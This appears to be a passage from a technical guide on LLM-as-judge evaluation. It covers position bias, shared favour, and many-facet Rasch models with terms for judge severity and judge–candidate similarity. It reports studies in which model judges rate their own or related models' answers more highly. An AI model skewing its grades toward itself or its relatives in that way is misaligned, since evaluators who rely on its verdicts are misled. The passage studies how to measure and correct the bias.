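Ranks avoid the problem of severity, since a judge can't put every answer near the top. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* had eight current models rank each other's answers to 620 questions from doctors. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), out of a possible seven. All eight favoured themselves, by between 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B and 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Current models therefore show a lift too, although this study measured self-preference and had not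 yet compared the rankings with doctors' opinions.

The same study shows that simpler measures can mislead. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges mostly put it first too, and its bias was 0.97 positions. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of competitors and still had a bias of 0.73 positions. On a five-point scale, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them 2.22 positions higher.

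### When the verdict depends on the order

In the Awuni study, the winner changed in 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The rate was 78.8% for the Gemma judge, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

Random error alone shouldn't push the reversal rate above 50%. If a judge prefers one answer and picks it with probability p each time, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. If the judge ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q, the winner changes whenever it picks the same position twice, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Gemma's rate fits a q of about 0.88. For Llama and Qwen, the reversal rate alone can't distinguish random error from a mild position bias.

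Counting a reversed pair as 0.5 for each answer removes the effect of position, but it also removes any family preference on that pair. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points, but those pairs may be unusual and come disproportionately from the steadier judges, so this isn't a better estimate of the bias. Counting reversed pairs this way probably loses little information about quality. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found that judges' verdicts matched a reference on only 47 to 51% of the pairs they reversed, compared with 60 to 69% of the others.

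The 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested were much steadier, but some judges still have position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly preferred the second answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no preference for either position.

### Favour that all the judges share

A crossed design only detects favour that differs between judges. If every judge gives a candidate the same undeserved credit, that credit becomes part of the candidate effect:

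b_c = real quality + shared favour.

Suppose every judge gives candidate X 60% support against candidate Y. X may deserve 60%, or the two may be equally good and every judge may favour X by 10 percentage points. The results would be the same in either case. A million more judgments would measure the 60% more precisely, but neither they nor more judges with the same preferences would show how much of it X deserves.

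Shared favour is most likely where models have a common taste that people lack. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with and without markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four of five judges chose the formatted version 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did, though the human sample was only 30 pairs and two annotators. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that models chose items described in model-written prose more often than people did. If one candidate in a crossed design is a human writer, every judge may underrate that writer.

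Strong judges also share mistakes. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs with known answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using judges from different developers therefore doesn't rule out shared favouritism.

Agreement between judges can't rule out favouritism either. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied answers in Indian languages. When rating whether the language was acceptable, models agreed with each other about as much as people did (correlations of 0.356 and 0.357), but models and people agreed less (0.207). On a criterion with verifiable requirements, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement between people. Shared favouritism is therefore a bigger concern for style and tone than for checkable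 facts.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, offer a partial solution. Their method looks for several hidden factors behind the judges' scores, such as quality and length, and reduced errors by up to 26.8% without using correct answers to fit the scores. By default, it treats the factor with the strongest shared effect on the judges' scores as quality, which would be wrong if that factor were length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the default may fail.

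*PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points (95% interval 5.3 to 10.1). But if all the judges grade the same pairs, the human ratings cancel out in the subtraction, leaving an ordinary column comparison. To detect favour that the control judges share, an evaluator has to check their excess over the human ratings before subtracting it.

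This check needs only a sample of the prompts, but the sample can't be tiny. If the judges give a candidate 60% support on 200 pairs and people give it 52%, the 8-point gap is barely larger than the margin of error on the human figure alone, which is about 7 points.

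## Fitting a many-facet Rasch model to model-given grades

In a crossed design, an evaluator can compare judges by their average grades, but these averages can mislead. If some grades are missing, a candidate's average depends on which judges graded it. When a candidate passes almost everything, a strict judge and a lenient one have little room to differ, so the gap between their grades shrinks even though their standards haven't changed. A many-facet Rasch model avoids these problems by estimating candidate ability, task difficulty and judge severity together, on a scale with no top or bottom.

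### From pass or fail to a rating scale

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the basic model in 1960 for tasks that a person either passes or fails. The chance of passing, P, depends only on the gap between the person's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of passing, measured in *logits*. A person whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes 50% of the time. A person whose ability is one logit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time, and at two logits above, 88%.

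In 1989 John Michael Linacre extended the model to other *facets*. Thomas Eckes, in a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), defines a facet as anything in the testing situation that affects scores systematically, such as the interviewer in a speaking test. For grades from language models, the main addition is the judge's severity α:

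log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − δ − α.

Suppose a candidate's ability is one logit above a task's difficulty. With a judge of severity 0.5, the candidate's log-odds of passing are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is a 62% chance. With a judge of severity −0.5, they are 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is an 82% chance. A candidate three logits above the task's difficulty would have a 92% chance with the first judge and a 97% chance with the second. The judges differ by one logit in both cases, but their pass rates differ by 20 percentage points for the first candidate and only 5 for the second.

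For a rating scale, the model applies the same idea to each step between neighbouring grades:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

P_k is the probability of grade k, and the *threshold* τ_k is how hard it is to get grade k instead of the grade below. On a four-point scale with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, the candidate one logit above the task would get these grades:

| Judge's severity | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Average |
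|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 29% | 49% | 18% | 2.80 |
| −0.5 | under 1% | 10% | 45% | 45% | 3.34 |

When two judges grade the same answer, θ and δ cancel, and the difference in their log-odds equals the difference in their severity. An evaluator can therefore compare two judges even if they graded different candidates, and two candidates even if different judges graded them. Rasch practitioners call this *invariance*, and it holds only if the grades fit the model.

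θ can stand for a candidate's ability or for the quality of a single piece of text. In the studies below, it describes an essay, a summary or a comment. The model is for grades on a scale or pass/fail verdicts. For pairwise verdicts, a Bradley–Terry model is enough.

### Connecting the data and fixing the zero

The Rasch model can put judges and candidates on one scale only if the sets of candidates that the judges grade overlap. Suppose judges A and B grade candidates 1 to 5, while judges C and D grade candidates 6 to 10. If candidates 1 to 5 get higher grades, they may be better or their judges may be more lenient. Adding one logit to the abilities of candidates 1 to 5 and to the severities of A and B would change none of the predicted grades, because the model uses only the difference between ability and severity. The software would still print a full set of estimates, so it's easy to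 miss the problem.

Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for Linacre's software, recommends checking the grading plan with made-up data before collecting grades. If the real data split into two disconnected groups, the best remedy is to have some judges grade candidates from both. If that's impossible, an evaluator who assigned candidates to the groups at random can assume that both groups have the same average ability. Without either remedy, comparisons are valid only within each group.

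Disconnection can also happen by accident. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes human raters who should change partners each session but never do. An automated system that sends all of a candidate's answers to the same two judges could produce the same result.

A complete crossed design is almost always connected, but it can still leave some values undetermined. A candidate that passes every task with every judge has no finite ability estimate, and only harder tasks will provide one. If the Rasch model has a term for each candidate and another for each developer, the grades also can't determine how to divide ability between the two, because each candidate has only one developer.

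Even connected data determine only differences in severity, so the evaluator has to choose a zero point. One common choice is to set the judges' average severity to zero, so a "severe" judge is severe only relative to this panel. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) instead set the human score's severity to zero. Switching to the judges' average preserved the judges' order and the distance between the most severe and the most lenient.

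### Estimating the values and their precision

There are three common ways to estimate the model:

- Joint maximum likelihood finds the abilities, difficulties, severities and thresholds that together make the observed grades most probable. It tends to spread the estimates too far apart when there are few grades per candidate.
- Marginal maximum likelihood assumes that abilities follow a distribution, usually a bell curve, and averages over it while estimating everything else.
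- Bayesian estimation starts with a plausible range for every value and narrows it using the grades.

Sunkavalli used both kinds of maximum likelihood and got the same order of severity from each, although the joint estimates were more spread out.

The choice matters more when there are few candidates. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated benchmark results under 18,000 conditions. Benchmarks usually have far more questions and far fewer test-takers than human exams, and the models' abilities may form clusters. They found that traditional methods could become too slow on large benchmarks, while faster ones could give unreliable rankings when models were few or unevenly spread. The simulations didn't include judges, but a bell curve is just as hard to justify for ten candidates when a judge grades them. A similar problem arises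 when there are few judges. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) recommend giving each judge a separate prior when there are only about five, because that is too few to estimate how judges in general are distributed.

Each estimate has a standard error. For pass/fail grades, when the other values are known, a candidate's standard error is

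1 / √(sum of P(1 − P) over its grades).

With 100 grades and a pass rate of 62%, the standard error of a candidate's estimated ability is 0.21 logits. With a pass rate of 97%, it is 0.59, because tasks that a candidate nearly always passes provide little information about how good it is. If the standard error is as large as the difference between two candidates, adding harder tasks will help more than adding easy ones.

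This formula treats all grades as independent, so resampling whole texts is safer when several judges grade the same texts, as in a crossed design. Sunkavalli refitted the model to 1,000 samples drawn this way.

### Checking whether the grades fit

The main checks of fit compare each grade with the grade the Rasch model predicts. Dividing the difference by its predicted standard deviation gives a standardised residual. *Outfit* is the average of the squared standardised residuals. *Infit* is the same average, but with more weight on grades that have a larger predicted variance. Both should be near 1.

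Suppose a judge fails an answer that had a 98% chance of passing. The squared standardized residual is 0.98/0.02, or 49. If the judge's other 49 grades have an average squared standardized residual of 1 and a P(1 − P) of 0.2, where P is the expected chance of a pass, its outfit is 1.96 but its infit is only 1.10. High outfit with normal infit therefore often means a few very surprising grades, which the evaluator should read individually. High infit is more serious because it means the judge is erratic on ordinary cases.

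The most widely used limits come from *Rasch Power Analysis* (Linacre, 2003). The checks in the last column draw partly on *Diagnosing Misfit* (Wright, 1991), which links high values to overuse of extreme grades, and low values to overuse of middle grades or to judges who seem unanimous.

| Infit or outfit | Linacre's interpretation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2.0 | Damages the measurement | Errors in recording grades, or instructions the judge misreads |
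| 1.5 to 2.0 | Unhelpful but not damaging | Overuse of the top and bottom grades |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Useful | Nothing further |
| Below 0.5 | Less useful, and can make reliability look too good | Overuse of the middle grades, or grades that aren't independent |

These limits are rules of thumb. *Detecting item misfit in Rasch models* criticises them for having no apparent basis in simulations, and notes that the range expected by chance depends on the sample size. A better check is to simulate grades from the fitted model and see what infit values they produce. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) did this for survey answers written by language models. Average infit was 0.88 in the simulated answers, and no question fell below 0.70, whereas six of the seven questions on each scale fell below 0.70 in the language models' answers. Those answers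 were more regular than the Rasch model predicted, though many of their infit values might have passed Linacre's test.

To fit the model, each judge has to be consistent, so that one severity value describes it well. Judges don't have to agree with each other. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that a severe judge and a lenient one should give the same text different grades.

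Thresholds should rise with the grades, since a 5 should be harder to get than a 4. Suppose a three-point scale has thresholds of 1 and then −1. The middle grade is then never the most likely, and its probability is at most about 16%. The usual remedy is to merge it with a neighbouring grade and refit the model.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness, most with five possible answers. The thresholds between answers were badly out of order for dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models still agreed well about violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), so high agreement between judges doesn't show that a scale works.

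A final check is *separation reliability*, which is the share of the variation in the estimates that isn't due to measurement error:

(variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimates.

If candidates' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 logit and standard errors of 0.4, reliability is 0.84. A value near zero means that the grades don't separate the candidates, so the evaluator needs more tasks or tasks of more suitable difficulty. For judges, a high value is undesirable because it means that they clearly differ in severity.

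Grades can be highly reliable and still be wrong. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one model to the grades that 17 small language models gave 1,600 news summaries, and another to grades from eight people. Reliability was 0.948 for the language models and 0.859 for the people. Much of the difference comes from the size of the panels. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 17 people of the same quality would have reached about 0.93. Mistakes that the judges share also raise reliability.

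### Why repeated calls to one judge are not independent evidence

An evaluator can ask the same judge to grade an answer several times, but the calls share the same severity and probably the same misreadings. If the calls always agreed, entering three of them as three separate judges would make standard errors about 42% too small.

Sunkavalli measured how much repetition helps. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. Differences in judges' general severity had a variance of 4,048. Judges' particular reactions to an essay or its topic added 3,716, and variation between repeated calls added only 1,877. Averaging more calls reduces only the last of these. If we treat the 12 judges as a sample of possible judges, the standard deviation of an essay's score around the judges' consensus would be roughly:

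| Grades per essay | Standard deviation in points |
|---|---|
| One call to one judge | 98 |
| Three calls to one judge | 92 |
| Unlimited calls to one judge | 88 |
| One call to each of three judges | 57 |

Part of the variation between calls came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation, depending on the judge.

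Consistent scores weren't necessarily accurate. Nine of the twelve judges reached a self-consistency of 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, with one call, and the other three needed two. But the best judge's error was smaller than the difference between two trained people's scores on only one of the four sets of English essays.

When a judge scores several criteria in one call, the scores can also depend on each other. A good first impression may raise all of them, which is called a *halo effect*. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation between criteria in the residuals, the part of the grades that the Rasch model can't explain, and found an average of 0.26. Among the six cheaper judges, using a separate call for each criterion cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16.

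It isn't clear whether model judges have a stronger halo effect than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they might, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When judges and people scored the same English essays on the same criteria, one of the two people had a halo effect at least as strong as any judge's.

The dependence also affects the fit statistics. Sunkavalli calculated them from the first call only, but infit still ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, a sign that the grades were far from independent. Sunkavalli therefore treated the Rasch model as a description of the data and checked every conclusion about severity against ordinary averages.

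Adding different judges also has a limit. If 100 judges grade a candidate's only answer, the ordinary many-facet Rasch model treats their grades as 100 separate pieces of evidence about the candidate's ability. But the answer may be unusually good or bad for that candidate, and more judges can't reveal that. Mignemi and colleagues address this by adding a term for how each candidate happened to perform on each task. A simpler precaution is to use many tasks.

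### Large differences in severity between current judges

Sunkavalli's judges differed greatly in severity when they scored practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. The gap of 219 points out of 1,000 corresponds to 2.72 logits.

Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 200 points from every essay's score leaves it unchanged. An evaluator who chose a judge by correlation alone could easily pick one that is far too strict for a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite.

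On the English essays, the most and least severe judges differed by 15 to 33% of the scale, while the two trained people differed by about 1%. The judges' range was larger partly because there were 11 of them and only two people, but by standard deviation, a fairer comparison, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges. When Sunkavalli reworded the marking instructions, the judges' order of severity changed considerably in English (a rank correlation of 0.56) but little in Portuguese (0.89).

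A single severity value may not describe a judge well. On the Portuguese essays, judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points higher than people did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Some of this difference arises because the essays were grouped by their human scores. If a human grader happens to score an essay too high, the essay is more likely to land in the top fifth, and even an accurate judge will then seem harsh.

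Sunkavalli checked for this on the English essays by grouping them by one human rater's score and comparing the judges' scores with the other rater's. Judges were still relatively generous to weak essays and harsh to strong ones on two of the four sets. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the opposite. In an evaluation of language models, a judge that is generous to weak work could appear to favour related models if those models are weak.

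Correcting for severity did not demonstrably change which judges agreed best with people. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half the Portuguese essays, removed it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by agreement with the human scores before and after the correction. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale. A reversal had to reach 0.107 to rule out chance, so the test could have missed smaller real changes.

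People wrote all of these essays, so the study measures severity, not similarity bias. In a complete crossed design, severity alone doesn't change the order of candidates' average scores, because every candidate has the same judges. It matters when candidates have different judges or must reach a fixed score.

Uneven assignment is common with human graders, whose ratings often serve as the reference for testing judges. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed ratings by 15 people of news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. The analysis gave each person a severity value and separate thresholds, which can be used to identify people who avoid the ends of the scale. In the raw ratings, one model trained on human feedback ranked below two other models. After the correction, it and another model trained the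 same way ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and the new ranking is uncertain. They fitted a separate model for each source, so the comparison depends on whether zero means the same thing in every fit. They tried a joint model with a term for the source but couldn't estimate it.

### Scales set by people and scales set by models

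Judges can also change what the scale measures. Sachdeva and Boudol compared a scale fitted to the nine language models' ratings with an existing scale based on ratings from more than 11,000 people. The two scales ranked comments similarly (rank correlation of 0.916). But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale, and the models answered yes to them only when the evidence was stronger.

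This matters if an evaluator uses a fixed cutoff, because a score of two logits above zero may mean different things on the two scales, even if both rank the comment in the same place. Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the models on the human scale by holding the human estimates fixed. All nine models labelled comments as hateful more readily than the median person did. Reversing the order of the questions changed the odds of a more hateful rating by a factor of up to 1.84, although the change was statistically significant only for the four least capable models.

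Cong and colleagues asked whether the same texts are hard for people and language models to grade. For each summary and criterion, they measured how far the grades were, on average, from the Rasch model's predictions, and called this *residual hardness*. It is high when grades stay unpredictable after the model accounts for the summary's quality, the grader's severity and the criterion's difficulty.

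People and language models agreed moderately about the quality of summaries (a correlation of 0.372) but hardly agreed about which ones were hard to grade (0.145). The quality correlation was low partly because the panels included very small models and untrained people. With only the three human experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation rose to 0.688 for quality but was still only 0.092 for hardness.

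For factual consistency, 75% of summaries were hard for models to grade, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for models and 57% for people. Noise probably explains part of the low correlation for hardness, since each value averages only a few residuals. Even so, good agreement on average quality is weak evidence that a judge will be reliable on a particular answer.

### Fix the measurement or add parameters?

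Statisticians disagree about what to do when grades don't fit the model. In Rasch practice, the model is a standard that the data should meet. Sachdeva and Boudol follow this approach, treating poor fit as information about the questions, the raters or the concept being measured. Under this approach, analysts respond to poor fit by rewriting a criterion, merging grades or replacing a judge.

The wider field of *item response theory* treats a model as a description of the data. If the description is poor, the statistician adds parameters. The most common addition is a slope φ, called *discrimination*:

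log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = φ(θ − δ − α − τ_k).

A judge's φ measures how sharply its grades separate good answers from bad ones. If φ is zero, its grades don't depend on quality. The ordinary many-facet Rasch model gives every judge the same φ, which Mignemi and colleagues argue may be unrealistic.

Suppose two judges both have a severity of zero, but one has a φ of 1.5 and the other a φ of 0.5. They grade a strong candidate one logit above the task and a weak one that is one logit below it:

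| | Strong candidate passes | Weak candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with φ = 1.5 | 82% | 18% |
| Judge with φ = 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

The second judge passes the weak candidate 20 percentage points more often. If that judge and the candidate are related, an evaluator who assumes the judges are equally consistent could mistake this difference for family preference.

Several models relax the assumption that judges are equally consistent. In the *generalized many-facet Rasch models* of Uto and Ueno, judges can differ in consistency and tasks can differ in discrimination. Mignemi and colleagues' *extended generalized* model adds terms for how a judge treats a particular criterion or candidate, and their *dynamic* version also lets consistency change over a grading session. Earlier *extended* many-facet models cover shifts in severity and habits in using the scale, but still assume equal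 consistency.

If judges have different slopes, the gap between two judges' log-odds depends on the candidate's ability, so invariance no longer holds. The model also gives more weight to judges with high slopes, whose grades best follow what the panel has in common. If most of the panel gives higher grades to a certain style, a judge that ignores style will look inconsistent and lose influence, so adding slopes would strengthen the shared bias.

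Extra parameters can also make results less accurate. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested methods of choosing a small set of benchmark questions and measured the quality of the selection with a rank correlation. On one benchmark, using each question's discrimination as well as its difficulty lowered the correlation by about 0.10, and allowing for guessing lowered it by another 0.09. On a second benchmark, using discrimination lowered it by only about 0.02, and allowing for guessing made almost no difference.

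That evidence concerns slopes for questions, which are harder to estimate than slopes for judges. A benchmark with 1,000 questions, ten candidates and three judges provides at most 30 grades for estimating each question's slope and 10,000 for each judge's. For most evaluations, it therefore makes sense to start with the ordinary Rasch model, keep a single slope for all questions, and add judge slopes if the fit statistics suggest that some judges are less consistent than others. If adding judge slopes changes the ranking, the evaluator should report both rankings and check the candidates whose rank changed against human ratings.

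## Adding judge-candidate similarity to the Rasch model

The ordinary many-facet Rasch model gives each judge a single severity value, which can't describe favouritism, because that raises the grades of some candidates and not others. When a judge grades its own answers generously, part of that generosity raises the estimate of the candidate's ability and part lowers the estimate of the judge's severity.

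Suppose three judges grade the same ten candidates, and one judge gives its own candidate an extra logit. If every grade carries the same amount of information, that candidate's estimated ability rises by 0.33 logits relative to the others, and the judge appears 0.10 logits more lenient than the other two. About 0.60 logits stay in the residuals.

*CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional companionship, uses a statistical model with terms only for candidate quality and judge severity. Its judges scored models from their own vendor 0.21 higher in English and 0.279 higher in Chinese. The researchers say their model "dilutes" this bias, which is accurate because averaging over more judges reduces the effect of one judge's favouritism without removing it.

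Severity can still explain most of the difference between judges. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimated the leniency of five judges. Their leniency differed by up to 1.10 logits, but they ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996). Such a high correlation doesn't rule out favouritism. If candidates' abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, a judge could give two of 20 candidates an undeserved half-logit and still have a correlation of about 0.99 with a fair judge.

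### A separate term for each pair

The most flexible remedy is to give every pair of judge and candidate its own term:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_c − δ_i − α_j − τ_k + γ_jc.

Here c is the candidate, i is the task and j is the judge. The interaction term γ_jc is positive when the judge grades the candidate higher than the rest of the equation predicts. Testing specialists call the search for such terms *interaction analysis* or *bias analysis*.

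As in the crossed design, the interaction terms must add up to zero for each judge and for each candidate. Otherwise, adding 0.5 to a candidate's ability and subtracting 0.5 from all its interaction terms would not change any predicted grade. With five judges and 20 candidates, that leaves (5 − 1) × (20 − 1) = 76 independent terms.

Winsteps' *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation* describes how the Facets program estimates them. It first fits the ordinary Rasch model and holds those values fixed. It then estimates each pair's term from the residuals (observed minus predicted grades). For pass/fail grades, a first approximation is

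γ_jc ≈ (sum of residuals) / (sum of P(1 − P)).

If a candidate has a predicted 62% chance of passing each of 100 tasks with a judge and passes 72 of them, the term is about 10/23.6, or 0.42 logits. Its standard error is about 0.21, so t, the ratio of the two, is about 2.

When one judge favours a candidate, fair judges can look harsh toward that candidate. In the example with three judges and ten candidates, the constraints turn the one-logit favour into a term of 0.6 for the generous judge and −0.3 for each of the other two. The terms would be the same if the generous judge were fair and the other two each marked the candidate down by one logit.

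Terms based on few grades are also noisy. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Eckes analyses a writing exam in which one rater gave an examinee almost three more points than predicted, summed over three criteria. The interaction term was large, at 3.57 logits, but with only three ratings its p-value was 0.09. Of the 611 pairs of rater and examinee in that exam, 3.9% had a t of at least 2 in either direction, about what chance would produce. For pairs of rater and criterion, the figure was 18.5%. These raters were less consistent across criteria than across examinees, so an evaluator of model judges should check both kinds of interaction.

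With many pairs, some will look biased by chance. Five judges and 20 candidates make 100 pairs, and a 5% threshold would flag about five of them even if every judge were fair. Eckes mentions two corrections. The Bonferroni method divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a pair needs a p-value below 0.0005. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/100, and flags that pair and all the pairs before it. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0012 and 0.0019 and the rest are spread evenly between 0.03 and 1, Bonferroni flags one pair and Benjamini–Hochberg flags four.

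Shrinkage deals with the size of the terms. Mignemi and colleagues assume that each rater's interaction terms come from a bell curve centred on zero, with a spread that the grades help to estimate. This pulls noisy estimates towards zero by the factor

(real spread)² / [(real spread)² + (standard error)²].

In an example from Winsteps, the estimated terms have a standard deviation of 0.47 logits and an average standard error of 0.32. The real spread is √(0.47² − 0.32²), or 0.34, and the shrinkage factor is 0.54, so an estimate of 0.60 would shrink to 0.32. According to Winsteps, a few extreme scores can make the real spread look too large.

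Raters may need different amounts of shrinkage. When Mignemi and colleagues analysed a clinical exam in which five experts scored 30 dental students, the expert-student terms had a standard deviation of about 1.0 logits for one expert and 0.17 for another. Shrinkage towards zero can also understate a model judge's favouritism towards its relatives. If a judge treats 18 unrelated candidates fairly and favours two relatives, its estimated spread will be small, so the method will heavily shrink the terms for those two relatives.

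### Testing groups of candidates

An evaluator can reduce the noise by grouping candidates and testing whether a judge's severity differs between groups, which is called *differential rater functioning*. Eckes tested whether raters in the writing exam treated women and men differently. One rater had 54 ratings in one group and 69 in the other, and the rater's terms for the two groups had standard errors of 0.28 and 0.25 logits, compared with more than 1 logit for an individual examinee. No rater showed a significant difference between women and men.

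Sachdeva and Boudol tested differential rater functioning in language models in two ways. For the effect of question order, they fitted a separate severity value to the ratings from each order and tested whether the values differed. This method, called separate calibration, suits a condition that the evaluator can switch on and off.

They used an interaction term to test whether severity depended on whom a comment targeted:

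log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α_j − τ_k − β_jm.

Here m is the targeted group, and a positive β_jm means that model j needs stronger evidence before it rates comments about that group as hateful. The nine models and 14 groups gave 126 terms, of which 82 were significant. The researchers report no correction for multiple tests, but chance would produce only about 13 significant terms even at a 10% threshold. The terms were also jointly significant (χ² = 2,723). Of 90 similar terms, one for each pairing of model and question, 30 were significant.

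All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human-based scale predicted. The researchers could detect this shared tendency because they used the human scale. If they had fitted the scale to the models' own ratings, most of the tendency would have been counted as part of the comments' own hatefulness scores.

People wrote these comments, so the study doesn't measure similarity bias. But the same equation works for model judges if m stands for the candidate's family. Each judge then has one term per family, estimated from all the grades it gave that family's models.

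### One coefficient for similarity

If the evaluator has measured how alike each judge and candidate are, one coefficient can replace all the interaction terms:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_c − δ_i − α_j − τ_k + λs_jc.

The similarity s_jc could be CAPA (the measure of shared errors), or 1 for models from the same family and 0 for others. The coefficient λ is the extra credit, in logits, for each unit of similarity. If λ is 2, a judge gives a candidate whose CAPA with the judge is 0.5 an advantage of 0.6 logits over an equally good one whose CAPA is 0.2.

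The coefficient needs no zero-sum constraint, but similarity has to vary in a way that separate averages for each judge and candidate can't explain. The usable part is

s_jc − (judge j's average) − (candidate c's average) + (overall average).

If this is zero for every pair, ability and severity can account for the whole effect of similarity, so the grades contain no information about λ.

A single coefficient is estimated from every grade, so it can detect a bias too small to show in any one pair. It also measures similarity bias directly, whereas a large interaction term could come from a judge marking down tables or from a misread instruction. However, this approach assumes that credit rises linearly with similarity and that every judge has the same slope. If judges favour only their own family, a coefficient on CAPA will attribute part of that bias to their grades of unrelated models that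 make similar mistakes.

The evaluator can relax the assumption about shape by using separate terms for a judge's own output and for its relatives' output, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues do in their regression on a reference score. The evaluator can also give each judge its own slope. When Chae and colleagues let self-preference vary between judges in their story experiment, its standard deviation across judges was 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the criterion. The average was not significant for any criterion, so a single coefficient for all ten judges would have hidden most of the effect.

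A compromise is to keep the interaction terms but shrink them towards λs_jc instead of zero. The estimate for a judge-candidate pair then stays close to λs_jc when the pair has few grades, but can move away from it when the evidence is strong. Mignemi and colleagues outline a similar extension, in which facts about the rater shift the centre of the bell curve, but they don't settle what constraints it needs. Shrinking towards λs_jc is probably the best option when there are many judges. Three or four judges provide too little information to estimate both the slope λ and the spread around it.

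### An example with two judges

Developers A and B each have one judge and one candidate, and both judges grade both candidates on the same tasks. The table shows each candidate's log-odds of passing a typical task:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Judge B | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Judge A puts its own candidate ahead by 0.8 logits, and judge B puts its own ahead by 0.4. Severity can't explain the disagreement, because it cancels when the same judge grades both candidates. The judges' combined favour toward their own candidates is therefore 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 logits.

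If both judges favour their own candidate equally, each adds 0.6 logits to that candidate's score. With judge A alone, candidate A leads by 0.8 before the correction and 0.2 after it. Candidate A averages 0.9 over both judges and candidate B averages 0.7, so the gap is 0.2 with or without the correction. The equal favour cancels because each candidate has one related judge.

The grades determine only the sum of the two judges' favour, not how to divide it. All of these explanations fit the four numbers perfectly:

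| Judge A's favour | Judge B's favour | Candidate A's real lead | Judge A's leniency relative to judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Candidate B is better in the first two rows and candidate A in the last two. Collecting more grades would make the four numbers more precise but wouldn't show which row is true, because the model has five unknowns (the overall level, the gap between the candidates, the difference in severity and each judge's favour) and only four numbers to estimate them from.

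Both extensions of the Rasch model select the third row. With s equal to 1 for related pairs and 0 for the others, λ is 0.6. The free terms are 0.3 for related pairs and −0.3 for unrelated ones, which is also a difference of 0.6. This agreement doesn't confirm the answer, because both extensions assume that the judges are equally biased, one through its single coefficient and the other through its constraints.

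A judge from a third developer would help. If judge C is neutral and gives candidate A 0.5 and candidate B 0.6, candidate A's real lead is −0.1. Judge A's favour is then 0.9 and judge B's is 0.3, as in the second row. But an evaluator can check that judge C is neutral only with a reference score.

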